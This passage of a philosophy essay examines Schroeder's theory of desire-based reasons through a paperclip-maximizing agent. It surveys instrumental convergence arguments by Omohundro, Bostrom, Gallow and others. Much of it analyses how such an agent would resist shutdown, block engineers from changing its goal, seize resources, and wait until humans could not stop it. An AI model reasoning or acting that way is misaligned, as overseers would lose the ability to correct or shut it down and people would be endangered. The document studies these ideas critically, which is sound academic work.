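An even weaker standard for promotion could save the poet example. McPherson quotes a remark in Schroeder's book that you have a reason to do something if there is "some chance" that it will get you home on time. If any chance of a benefit is enough, we can ignore *h* and *c*, and the maximizer has a reason to help Katie as long as *g* is greater than zero, which it surely is.

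Almost any action has some chance of leading to almost anything. McPherson mentions scratching your ear, running the other way and trying to drive your car off a cliff, each of which gets you home on time in some possible scenario. If probabilities are degrees of belief, on a standard view we should give zero probability only to logical falsehoods. If they are objective chances, there is still a tiny chance that some extremely unlikely quantum event will get you home.

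McPherson also has a case that mirrors Mary's. His keys are in the kitchen, but he falsely believes that Amy has them. If he also falsely believes that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find his keys, but he won't if he correctly believes that she is far away. So a given false belief has some chance of helping you get what you want. If some chance is enough to give someone a reason, Mary has a reason to believe falsehoods as well as a reason to avoid them.

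The result that threatens Schroeder's view is that every consideration is a reason for everyone to do everything, which McPherson calls *explosion*. He recognises that explosion doesn't follow from these chances alone. Even if scratching your ear might get you home, Katie's need doesn't obviously explain why it might, so her need needn't be a reason for you to scratch it. But Schroeder needs a notion of explanation loose enough that her need explains why helping her would serve any desire at all. McPherson conjectures that on any notion that loose, her need will also explain why *harming* her would serve any desire.

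He doesn't prove this, but it is easy to find a case where it is true of the maximizer. Suppose that the maximizer wants to steal the steel in a warehouse, and that Katie, who guards it, will raise the alarm if she survives. Because she is trapped, an attempt to kill her is almost certain to succeed. Her need for help is therefore part of what explains why killing her would lead to more paperclips. By Schroeder's definition, her need for help is a reason for the maximizer to kill her. This doesn't require the idea that some chance is enough, since killing her would raise the expected number of paperclips above what doing nothing would produce.

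Schroeder's general defense of unwelcome reasons is that we mistake very weak reasons for no reason at all. For example, he claims that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds obviously false, but slightly less so when he says that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less still when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons can get. He explains that people normally mention a reason only when it is worth considering. When we hear that someone has a reason, we therefore assume that it is fairly weighty, and we reject the claim because that assumption is false. Perhaps we similarly deny that Katie's need is a reason to kill her only because it would be a terrible reason.

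Gregory doesn't think this defence works for facts like the existence of the road to his workplace. He finds it hard to see how the road could have even a tiny weight as a reason for making friends. In Katie's case the idea makes sense, but the defence doesn't achieve much, because if her need is a reason both to help her and to kill her, everything depends on how weighty these reasons are. Sobel makes a related complaint about the theory as a whole. If desires give us reasons to do almost anything and don't determine how much those reasons weigh, they offer hardly any guidance about what to do.

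Schroeder could also limit the theory to informed desires, and thinks this would be easy as long as the restriction doesn't itself appeal to anything normative. This might remove some of the strange reasons people have because of their mistakes. It wouldn't help Katie, because the maximizer isn't making a mistake.

Full explosion seems avoidable. Suppose the maximizer could melt its finished paperclips into a puddle. A miracle might turn the puddle into even more paperclips, but the maximizer should still expect fewer than if it did nothing, so on Schroeder's baseline it has no reason to melt them. Explosion is also less of a danger because the maximizer has only one desire. Ronnie wants so many things that nearly any action might serve one of them, but an action that is bad for paperclips serves nothing the maximizer wants. Even so, the maximizer can have both a reason to help Katie and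 a reason to kill her, which is still a problem for anyone who hoped to find protection for her in the theory.

### Selectivity, intelligibility and common sense

McPherson thinks that Schroeder needs accounts of promotion and explanation that meet three conditions. They must be selective, giving everyone some reasons but not reasons for everything. They must be intelligible, so that we can see why a fact related to a desire in the way they describe should count in favour of an action. And they must fit something close to common-sense morality. He doesn't believe the theory will ever meet all three.

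If we measure promotion by the expected number of paperclips, the maximizer has reasons for some actions and not others. Making wire raises the number and melting paperclips lowers it. McPherson's worry comes from the variety of possible desires. That variety made it hard to see how everyone could have a reason to help Katie. Once we make promotion so easy that every desire supports helping her, the same variety makes it hard to see why every desire wouldn't support everything else. The problem arises for the reasons that the maximizer shares with everyone else, though not for the maximizer considered alone, since it has no variety of desires. A reason to avoid false beliefs seems to be one of these shared reasons. A reason to help Katie would have to hold for Ronnie, for the maximizer, and for an agent that wanted there to be no paperclips, or no people.

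Intelligibility is less of a problem than McPherson suggests. He thinks most plausible accounts of promotion are too strict for Schroeder's purposes, and that the others may lead to explosion. But we can understand why even a tiny rise in the expected number of paperclips would count in favour of an action for an agent that wants paperclips, as the choice between Compromise and Scenic showed. We can't understand, though, why a remote chance of one more paperclip should count in favour of an action that will almost certainly destroy a million. So it seems that an account of promotion can be easy to satisfy without implying that any chance of getting what the agent wants is enough.

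This account does much worse on common-sense morality. McPherson observes that promotion and explanation apply to any desire and any fact, whereas moral reasons are about particular things, such as other people's needs. Expecting moral reasons to emerge when we relax such a general relation looks to him like wishful thinking. The maximizer has a reason to free Katie if she operates the wire mill, but it has the same kind of reason, perhaps a better one, to pull a lorry full of steel out of a ditch. If somebody automates the mill, the reason to free Katie may disappear even though she needs help as much as before, which common-sense morality doesn't allow. Schroeder would need an independent argument that what is good for people is generally good for paperclips, and no account of promotion could provide it.

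### Schroeder's replies

McPherson's paper appeared in a 2012 symposium on the book in *Philosophical Studies*, alongside Shafer-Landau's *Three problems for Schroeder's hypotheticalism* and a reply from Schroeder. In the reply, Schroeder agrees that the book contains very little about how desires would explain moral reasons, and blames "youthful optimism". He says he was so taken with the thought that his theory did better than its rivals that he worried too little about whether it did well enough.

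Schroeder responds to explosion by denying that any chance of success is enough for promotion, though he admits that the book suggests it is. He is also "far from sure" that the book's official formula, with doing nothing as the baseline, is the right one. This answers part of McPherson's argument, since the most extreme version of explosion follows from a view that Schroeder doesn't hold. But he offers no new account of promotion. He compares his task to walking a tightrope, because promotion has to be weak enough to explain moral reasons without being so weak that it gives everyone far too many others. He says he doesn't know whether this is possible, and thinks that to find out he will have to try to explain particular moral reasons, which he had hoped to avoid.

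Schroeder also explains why he can't accept explosion and insist that most of the extra reasons are very weak. On his account, the weight of a reason depends on further reasons to place weight on it, and everyone who deliberates must share these further reasons. If everyone had reasons to do everything, everyone would have reasons to place more weight on any given reason, and no reason would be weightier than another. The maximizer's reason to kill Katie would then be no less weighty than its reason to help her.

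The reply's most important change is to the overdetermination hypothesis. Schroeder reports that Shafer-Landau distinguished two claims the book might be making. The ambitious one is that pretty much any desire can explain moral reasons, and the weaker one is that every agent has *some* desire that can explain them. The weaker claim could be true even if most desires had nothing to do with morality, and Schroeder now thinks it is the right way to develop the theory. He accepts that this puts him in roughly the same position as David Velleman, who has suggested that one must have a particular desire to be an agent at all. Both must now make ambitious claims about what agency involves. An agent that wants only paperclips is a counterexample to the weaker claim unless the desire for paperclips can explain moral reasons or the claim was never meant to cover such an agent.

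Schroeder has independent grounds for limiting which agents his theory must cover. Children and some sophisticated animals seem to act for reasons but can't recognise or appreciate the force of moral ones, so he doubts that moral reasons apply to them, or at least with the same force. A theory might therefore need to explain only why all *moral* agents have moral reasons. *Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality*, a critical paper on the book, also concludes that the theory's problems push it towards a more modest kind of objectivity.

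Schroeder then explores one such explanation, without quite committing himself to it. When morality requires something of us, other people have reasons to expect us to do it and to censure us if we don't. So one might first explain why all moral agents have a reason to expect certain behaviour of one another, and then why each has a reason to live up to other people's legitimate expectations. For the second step, an agent needs only a desire that living up to those expectations would satisfy, such as a desire for esteem, love or approval, or even just not to be despised. Schroeder doubts that this could fully explain why we should act morally, but he hopes that it is one of several overlapping explanations.

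Starting from a desire for approval is an improvement on trying to derive a reason to help Katie from an arbitrary desire. People who live up to what others legitimately expect of them are generally better liked, so a desire for approval is fairly reliably connected to decent behaviour, much as Mary's desire for shoes is to true belief. This also begins to answer McPherson's main complaint, by explaining why moral reasons are so often about how we treat other people. But it works only for agents with social desires. The maximizer doesn't want anyone's approval for its own sake. It might want approval as a way of getting wire, but then it would have a reason to live up to people's expectations only while their approval helped it make paperclips.

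On this view the maximizer probably isn't a moral agent, but the comparison with children and animals doesn't fully justify excluding it. Children and animals can't appreciate moral reasons, whereas the maximizer has accurate beliefs about people, so it can know exactly what they expect of it and why they would condemn it. It lacks only a desire to do what they expect. Schroeder could reply that knowing this isn't the same as appreciating a reason, because on his account desires make facts strike us as reasons. Without social desires, the maximizer might be as unable to appreciate moral reasons as a small child. But then whether moral reasons apply to an agent depends on what kind of thing it wants, which the overdetermination hypothesis was supposed to rule out.

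## Survival and resources as reasons shared by almost any goal

It is much easier to show that almost any desire supports staying in existence than that almost any desire supports helping Katie. Suppose the roof of a warehouse is about to fall in. If Ronnie is inside, he has a reason to leave, because he can't dance if the roof crushes him. The maximizer has a reason to leave too, because it can't run its factories if it is crushed. If an agent had nearly any other desire, the state of the roof would still help explain why leaving would serve that desire. Schroeder wanted to make the same argument about Katie, with her need in place of the agent's own danger. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence use the argument about survival to predict what a machine would do when they know nothing about its goals.

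### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that most goals require resources, so rational systems will develop similar subgoals whatever they ultimately want. He calls these subgoals drives, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that one can feel and resist. People don't normally have an urge to fill in their tax returns, but most have a reason to, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with much else they want. The maximizer's drives are reasons of this kind. Omohundro derives them for a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible, and his derivations need only small changes to fit an agent that wants paperclips.

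A robot whose goal is to win chess games can't win any after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If a roboticist seems likely to keep trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. The maximizer's case is slightly different, because it doesn't care who makes the paperclips. If another machine with the same goal took over its factories, there might be just as many paperclips without it. So it has a reason to survive only if its survival would raise the expected number of paperclips. It nearly always would, since hardly anyone else wants as many paperclips as possible. Omohundro expects systems to make copies of themselves as insurance, but he thinks a system with copies will usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. The maximizer would lose its reason to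 survive only when its own body was the last metal left to turn into paperclips.

The maximizer similarly has a reason to preserve its goal. If an engineer gave it the goal of making staples instead, it would make fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to stop the engineer. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive, at least for software that can easily change bodies or duplicate itself. That seems right for the maximizer, because far fewer paperclips would be lost if its body perished but a copy with the same goal carried on than if its body carried on with a different goal. Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals, or discard part of its goals to save storage space. The maximizer has almost nothing to discard, but it might benefit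 from becoming trustworthy if it needed partners.

A system that reasons better will find better ways of getting what it wants, so almost any goal also supports self-improvement. Omohundro expects systems to build precise models of their own design and to remove whatever irrationalities they find. We have stipulated that the maximizer already reasons well about means and ends, but it could still reason faster or about more things at once.

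The chess robot would benefit from computing power, chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get money, and Omohundro points out that it could do so by robbing banks. He thinks systems will generally prefer to acquire resources sooner, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. If someone else has the resources, a system could get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. All this applies even more directly to the maximizer, because it can make steel into paperclips, while steel helps a chess player only indirectly.

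Finally, a system has a reason to use its resources efficiently. It has to discover an improvement only once and then benefits for the rest of its life, so it is best to make improvements early. Omohundro adds the resource balance principle, that a system should divide resources among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each. If another megawatt would yield 500 more paperclips at the furnace but only 300 at the wire mill, the maximizer should move power from the mill to the furnace until the difference disappears.

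Bostrom's own list, as Gallow gives it in *Instrumental Divergence*, is similar: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological advancement and resource acquisition. Bostrom claims that having these things would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Like Schroeder, he allows exceptions. Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to kill itself, which has no reason to protect itself when it gets the chance to die.

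### Why the argument works better for survival

Sharadin illustrates shared reasons with a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Some technical puzzles aside, every agent has a reason to press it, because what it does depends on what the agent wants.

Survival and resources are like a weaker version of the button. If Ronnie survives, someone will still be trying to get Ronnie dancing, and if the maximizer survives, something will still be trying to make paperclips. More money or steel helps each of them pursue the goal they already have. Katie's recovery is different because she will go on to pursue what she wants, whoever rescued her. We can therefore expect an agent's own survival to serve its goal without knowing what the goal is, but we can't expect Katie's survival to serve that goal.

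The drives also differ from the reasons Schroeder was looking for. Katie's need was meant to be a reason for *everyone* to help *Katie*. The danger to the maximizer is a reason for the maximizer to save itself, but Ronnie's love of dancing gives him no reason to save the maximizer. When every agent has a reason to gather resources, each has a reason to gather them for itself, so two agents with the same drives may want the same piece of steel.

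### Hopeful and fearful uses

Sharadin compares Bostrom's argument with five earlier arguments that rest on reasons of this sort.

| Who makes the argument | What almost any goal supports, on this view |
|---|---|
| Kant | Wanting a world in which people sometimes help one another, since agents with limited powers will sometimes need help |
| John Rawls | Securing a share of "primary goods", which people would want whatever their idea of a good life |
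| Korsgaard | Valuing one's own capacity to have goals |
| Schroeder | Doing what morality requires |
| Epistemic instrumentalists | Believing what the evidence supports |
| Bostrom | Acquiring resources without limit and eliminating threats |

Sharadin calls the first five uses optimistic because they give agents reasons to do things that we can agree are mostly good, though he finds each use controversial. The arguments all have the same form as Bostrom's, so their much more optimistic conclusions must come from what the philosophers assume about agents and their circumstances.

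On the common interpretation that Sharadin gives, Kant assumes that agents have limited bodies and minds. A maximizer that couldn't mine its own ore would fit this assumption and would have a reason to want people to be helpful, or at least helpful to it, but one that could do everything for itself would not have this reason.

Rawls's case is more striking, because the all-purpose means he expects everyone to want are much the same as the resources Bostrom expects a machine to seize. Rawls reaches a hopeful conclusion because he imagines people choosing principles of justice together, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides from them who they will be. They have to settle for principles that protect everyone, in case they turn out to need protection themselves. The maximizer has the same reason to want all-purpose means, but it knows who it is, so that reason need not lead it to favour justice.

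Korsgaard hopes to derive respect for humanity from the value of one's own capacity for goals. The maximizer certainly has a reason to protect its capacity to pursue paperclips. It has no obvious reason to value a capacity to take up other goals, since using it would probably be bad for paperclips, and it is even harder to see what reason it could have to value that capacity in Katie. But a reason to believe what the evidence supports seems to apply to the maximizer as much as to Mary in the shoe example. This is encouraging only if accurate beliefs lead to nothing terrible, and the maximizer could use accurate beliefs about concrete to demolish a hospital as well as to build one.

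An agent may have reasons of both kinds at once. If Katie operates the wire mill, the maximizer has its reason to help her, but it may also have a reason to seize the mill rather than keep paying her for wire. Neither argument settles which reason is weightier.

### A model of an agent that takes what it can use

An agent that cares only about paperclips might still leave people alone, for instance because there is plenty of metal elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to find out when this would happen. Its main assumptions are these:

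- The universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and that action and the region's current state determine what state the region is in next.
- The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through this pool.
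- The agent assigns a utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is by its own lights, to the final state of each region. Its total utility is the sum: U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.
- The agent follows a strategy with the highest total utility that its resources allow.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that produces something new and may need some resources, but causes no lasting loss of them. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least that much.

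Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch, and its best strategy leaves it enough spare resources to get the lunch. Then it can take the lunch and do no worse, so at least one of its best strategies takes resources from the region. But leaving them may be just as good. Now let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from this one. If the resources from the cheap lunch would make possible a strategy elsewhere worth more than *u*, then *every* best strategy takes resources from the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing achieves at most *u* elsewhere, and sparing the region gains nothing, since the agent is indifferent to it.

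The result also holds for an agent that cares a little. If Δ is the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's utility, and V is the value of the strategy elsewhere that the region's resources would pay for, then every best strategy still takes resources from the region whenever

V > *u* + Δ.

A mild preference for leaving people undisturbed would therefore protect them only from an agent with little to gain by disturbing them.

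The maximizer would like every region to contain more paperclips, so it isn't indifferent to any region in the required sense. It is indifferent only to the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's simpler example, the Bit Universe, fits it better. Each region is a row of symbols, each 0, 1 or X, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns the symbol into an X, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it burns nearly everything there to make 1s elsewhere, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert. If it does care about the region, it leaves at most one 0, because it could burn one of two remaining 0s and use the energy to convert the other.

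Let a 1 be a paperclip and a 0 be any other usable matter, including people. If all regions count equally, a universe that starts with a hundred 0s ends with fifty paperclips and fifty burnt symbols. An agent's concern for what happens in a region doesn't protect the people there if the agent cares only about how many paperclips the region contains.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. But their model shows why plentiful metal in the asteroids isn't enough to keep people safe, since the agent can take metal from both the asteroids and the Earth. Anyone who claims it would leave the Earth alone has to show that the resources there aren't worth the effort of taking them, which is hard to believe when each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

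The general theorems are weaker than this suggests, because they establish only that the agent will take *something* from a region, which might mean mining an empty desert or buying wire at the market price. The agent in the Bit Universe takes nearly everything because it loses nothing by burning a symbol and nobody resists. It can also act in every region at once, whereas a real maximizer with a limited number of machines might have better uses for them for a thousand years than fighting over the Earth. The agent also always knows which strategy is best, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge is unrealistic. They also say that the model handles self-preservation only crudely, because the agent isn't part of the universe on which it acts. The model therefore supports the drive for resources better than the drive to survive.

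### Moderate and extreme resources

Sharadin thinks that Bostrom's argument is much weaker once we ask what the agent has a reason to do *rather than* acquire extreme resources. He compares it with an argument about a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this is alarming only if those are likely to be his only options.

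Almost any goal supports acquiring extreme resources rather than none, but an agent will rarely have to choose between the two. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent the choice from arising by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. The danger would come from a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than *moderate* ones, which many goals don't support. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class had better not acquire a million. The same holds if promotion is measured by fit, because unneeded resources don't bring the world any closer to what the agent wants.

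This is a good objection to the claim that almost *any* goal would make a powerful agent dangerous, but it doesn't show that the maximizer would be safe. However many paperclips there are, another tonne of steel could become more of them, so the maximizer would still have a reason to want more after spending its basic income on wire. Sharadin accepts that agents with certain goals could be very dangerous. He objects to inferring the danger without examining the goal, but here we infer it from the goal itself.

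Sharadin has another reply that does apply to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Even if *having* extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, *pursuing* them may not be better than pursuing moderate ones, because it is harder and can fail more disastrously. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not spend his life pursuing them. Gallow makes the same distinction and accuses Bostrom of moving too quickly from what would be valuable for an agent to have to what it would be rational to seek.

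This point does apply to the maximizer, and we can state it in terms of paperclips. Let M be the number it can expect if it pursues moderate resources. If it pursues extreme resources, let *q* be its chance of success, L the number it will get if it succeeds, and F the number it will get if it fails. It then has a reason to pursue extreme resources rather than moderate ones if and only if

*q*L + (1 − *q*)F > M.

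Suppose that a paperclip maximizer would make 40 units of paperclips with moderate resources, 1,000 with extreme resources, and none if it tried to get extreme resources and failed, perhaps because humans would destroy it. It should then pursue extreme resources if its chance of success is greater than 4 per cent. If extreme resources would yield a million units, a chance of one in 20,000 would be enough. The risk of failure is therefore a serious consideration only for a weak maximizer.

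The paperclip maximizer also doesn't have to decide once and for all how many resources to pursue. It could pursue moderate resources for a century, use them to become stronger, and pursue the rest when failure had become unlikely. The risk of failure would then give it a reason to wait, and people would be safe from it only as long as waiting served its goal.

Gallow adds that we shouldn't assume that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a very intelligent agent. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and intelligence doesn't settle what an agent wants. Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, for example, because he values the time it would take more than the money. But we know what the maximizer wants. It has nothing else to do with its time and doesn't mind hard work or guilt, so the only drawback of pursuing resources is a loss of paperclips, which the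 inequality already takes into account.

### Desires chosen at random

Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by a function D that assigns each possible world W a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies her. He then supposes that D is chosen at random from all such functions, describes a decision, and asks what Sia would probably do if she were perfectly rational. He says there is a *bias* towards an option if the probability that Sia chooses it is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of options.

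He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires unchanged, and towards choices that give her more options later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such. If he is right, we should not expect an agent to pursue the most familiar items on Bostrom's list when we know nothing about its desires.

How one chooses desires at random makes a great difference. Gallow allows Sia's satisfaction with one world to be independent of her satisfaction with any other, so two worlds that differ by a single paperclip might be her best and her worst. Most things that people would call goals aren't like that. Gallow himself identifies his probability distribution over desires as the assumption to challenge, and asks his critics which distribution they would prefer.

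We know what the maximizer desires, so we don't need a distribution over possible desires. If it values every paperclip equally, D(W) can be the number of paperclips in W. Random desires aren't biased towards resources, but that is no evidence about what this agent has reason to do, just as most people's lack of interest in collecting stamps is no evidence about a stamp collector.

But Gallow's approach creates a problem for Schroeder. Gallow proves that if two actions in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would make the first more rational and infinitely many others the second. Helping Katie and leaving her under the shelf have different expected consequences, so infinitely many possible desires favour leaving her there. This doesn't refute the overdetermination hypothesis, because those desires could still be a small proportion of all possible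 desires. Also, Gallow's function represents everything an agent wants, while Schroeder needs only one of an agent's desires to support the reason. But if we have no ground for expecting a random desire to favour gathering resources, we seem to have even less for expecting it to favour helping Katie. It would be inconsistent to use Gallow's results against Bostrom's argument about resources and then rely on Schroeder's argument about Katie.

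The idea that agents seek power survives only as a bias towards having more choices. If an early action leaves more choices open, then more of Sia's possible plans begin with that action, so a randomly chosen desire is more likely to favour one of them. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and Gallow doesn't know which effect is usually larger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent might value its options, as humans do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. People who refrain from seizing power usually do so because they care about other things too. The maximizer cares only about paperclips, so it would cause a catastrophe to keep its options open whenever it expected more paperclips as a result. It would give up its options just as readily for the same reason, for example by turning uncommitted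 steel into paperclips.

### An agent with only one goal

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these arguments tend to assume a unitary optimizer, an agent whose single overriding goal determines everything it does. An agent with many values has to compromise, but those values also help it think by directing its attention to steps that have worked before, rather than the astronomical number that might conceivably lead to a goal. On this view, an agent obsessed with paperclips would never get beyond a very small niche.

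This might be a good reason not to expect a powerful paperclip maximizer. But it doesn't affect what reasons such an agent would have if it existed, and the maximizer has one goal by stipulation. The agent also might not need many *final* values to concentrate on promising steps. It could learn from experience that energy and tools are usually worth having, and look for those first. The drives themselves might then direct it to promising steps, which the critics think requires a variety of values.

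*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. A firefighter who wants to live may also want to save the people in a burning building, and may have most reason to go in. For most agents, then, we need further argument to show that survival serves what they want overall. We don't need it for the maximizer, because it has only one goal.

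### Giving up the goal

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for goal preservation altogether. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality. Southan et al. argue that an agent does not violate means-rationality by abandoning its goal, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

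In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice of cake from a friend. On Monday there was no cake for her to decline, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. So it seems she never failed to do what the goal required while she had it.

An obvious reply is that Ronya went wrong on Monday night, when she still had the goal and could see that dropping it would lead her to decline the cake. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they won't have when they fail. This is more plausible for Ronya than for the maximizer. We can easily read her goal as eating cake for as long as she wants to be a person who eats cake, in which case giving it up loses nothing by the goal's own standards. The maximizer wants there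 to be as many paperclips as possible, whatever it will want tomorrow. If an engineer is coming on Tuesday to change its goal to making staples, it can already see on Monday that there will be fewer paperclips unless it keeps the engineer out.

Southan, Ward and Semler are asking what means-rationality requires, while Schroeder is defining only what it takes for something to be a reason. On Monday the maximizer still wants paperclips, and the engineer's plan helps explain why locking the door would promote what it wants. The plan is therefore a reason for it to lock the door, even if ignoring this reason wouldn't be irrational.

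The reason could also favour letting the engineer in. Omohundro expects a defeated system to accept a change that preserves part of its goal if the alternative is destruction. If the engineer offers to make the maximizer care equally about paperclips and staples, and will otherwise scrap it, the maximizer has a reason to unlock the door, because a factory that makes some paperclips is better than no factory.

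## How much weight a reason to respect humans would carry

Suppose the maximizer has a reason to lift the shelf off Katie. It also has a reason to make paperclips instead, and what it ought to do depends on which reason is weightier. Schroeder agrees that it isn't enough for everyone to have some reason to behave morally. He thinks that if murder is really wrong, everyone must have a pretty good reason not to commit it, and everyone's reason must be equally good. Evers reports that Richard Joyce builds this requirement into the concept of a moral reason. If Joyce is right, and no reason is weighty for everyone regardless of what they want, then our moral claims are systematically false, even if everyone has a weak reason to be decent.

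Weighty reasons are hard to derive from the overdetermination hypothesis, which requires only that behaving morally serve a desire about as well as Compromise does when the odds are tiny. But as those odds fall towards zero, so does the advantage of Compromise over Scenic. Schroeder admits that such reasons are hardly worth taking into account.

### Proportionalism

This worry depends on a thesis that Schroeder calls Proportionalism. When a desire explains a reason, the reason's weight varies with the strength of the desire and with how well the action promotes it. Ronnie's case seems to support both halves. If he came to love dancing more, he would have a weightier reason to go to the party, and if there were dancing all over town, he would have a less weighty one. Proportionalism doesn't specify a formula, but the simplest would be

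weight = *s* × *d*,

where *s* is the strength of the desire and *d* is the degree to which the action promotes it.

For Ronnie, both numbers matter. If he cares enough about Katie, he can have a weighty reason to do something that will help her only slightly. The maximizer has one desire, so *s* is the same for all its reasons. When we compare two of them, *s* cancels, and the ratio of their weights is the ratio of their values of *d*. If the maximizer came to want paperclips twice as much, every reason it has would become twice as weighty, but what it ought to do would not change.

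We can measure *d* by the expected gain in paperclips over doing nothing. In the factory example, idling yields 10 units, trading with the humans 40, and dismantling their cities 90. Trading therefore gains 30 and dismantling gains 80, so the reason to dismantle the cities is almost three times as weighty as the reason to trade. If lifting the shelf off a retired poet would yield one extra paperclip and an afternoon of bending wire would yield 5,000, the reason to help her is one five-thousandth as weighty as the reason to bend wire instead.

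Sharadin quotes Bostrom's description of an agent of this kind, whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for a long time, but once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them, its behaviour would "take a sinister turn". Under Proportionalism, the agent would then be doing what it had most reason to do.

Schroeder has trouble with Proportionalism in human cases too. His would-be axe-murderer, Cousin Lucille, has a reason to stake out victims. If she wants to be a successful axe-murderer above all else, Proportionalism implies that she *ought* to stake them out. It also implies that his Aunt Margaret, who wants to recreate a scene from a *Martha Stewart Living* catalogue on Mars, ought to start building a spacecraft in her backyard if she wants this enough. We might concede that these women have some reason to do these things, but it's much harder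 to believe that they ought to. The maximizer is a purer case, because it has no other desires that might outweigh the alarming one. So Proportionalism gives too little weight to the maximizer's reasons to help people and too much to its reasons to harm them. Schroeder rejects Proportionalism.

### Weight as the weight one ought to give

Anyone who rejects Proportionalism has to say what else could make one reason weightier than another. Schroeder quotes Sarah Broadie's version of this challenge, from a book on Aristotle: if an agent's degree of commitment to something doesn't depend on how much she desires it, what does it depend on? He suspects that most Humeans accept Proportionalism because it is the most readily available answer.

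Schroeder's own answer starts from what people mean when they call a reason weighty. They mean that it *ought* to carry a lot of weight in deliberation, not that it has a large effect on anyone's thinking. "Ought" presumably means the same here as in "Ronnie ought to go to the party", so one account should cover both. If being weighty simply consisted in being closely related to a strong desire, our account of what one ought to place weight on couldn't extend to anything else one ought to do. Schroeder makes a parallel point about "good", which should mean the same in "a good reason" as in "a good knife".

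Schroeder therefore explains a reason's weight by further reasons. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle, which is a fairly good reason to believe that he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim. This is a reason to place less weight on what you saw, though it isn't evidence that Tom is innocent. If there is a third identical brother, Tam, you should place even less weight on it. If their mother says that Tim is in Bangkok, you have a reason to place less weight on the fact that Tim exists. If she is a notorious liar, you have a reason to place less weight on what she says, and so on. Eventually there is nothing more of this kind to learn, and Schroeder thinks this settles how weighty your original reason is.

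Desires directly explain only which reasons an agent has. Those reasons explain how weighty the others are, and the weights explain what the agent ought to do. In passages that Evers quotes from the book, Schroeder turns this into a two-part rule about two sets of reasons, A and B, such as the reasons for and against doing something.

1. *Base.* A is weightier than B if there is at least one reason in A and there are none in B.
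2. *Recursion.* A is also weightier than B if the reasons to place more weight on A are weightier than the reasons to place more weight on B, counting only reasons of the right kind.

Suppose a friend of Tom's insists that Tom was at home all day. You now have a reason to believe that Tom stole the book and a reason to believe that he didn't, so Base doesn't apply. Then you find out that the friend lies to protect Tom. This is a reason to place more weight on what you saw than on what the friend said. If there is no reason to do the opposite, then by Base the reasons to favour what you saw are weightier than the reasons to favour what the friend said. It follows by Recursion that what you saw is weightier than what the friend said, and no step in this argument depends on the strength of a desire.

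### Ryan, who can't stand Katie

The words "of the right kind" are meant to exclude reasons that come from disliking someone. Katie's need is supposed to be a reason for Ryan to help her, as it is for everyone. But Ryan can't stand her, and this may give him many reasons to place less weight on her need. If those reasons counted, moral reasons would carry little weight for anyone with enough spite.

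Schroeder excludes reasons of the wrong kind by comparing deliberation with a game. He thinks some chess moves are incorrect because there are reasons to follow the rules, which people have because they are playing chess. A player's wish to lose to his boss may be an excellent reason to leave his queen unprotected, but it doesn't make that a good move. In general, the right kind of reasons for an activity are the ones people have because they are engaged in it. Placing weight on reasons is just deciding what to do, which every agent does. So the right kind of reasons to place weight on a reason are the agent-neutral ones, which every agent has. Ryan's dislike of Katie gives him reasons that other people lack, so it doesn't affect how much weight her need carries.

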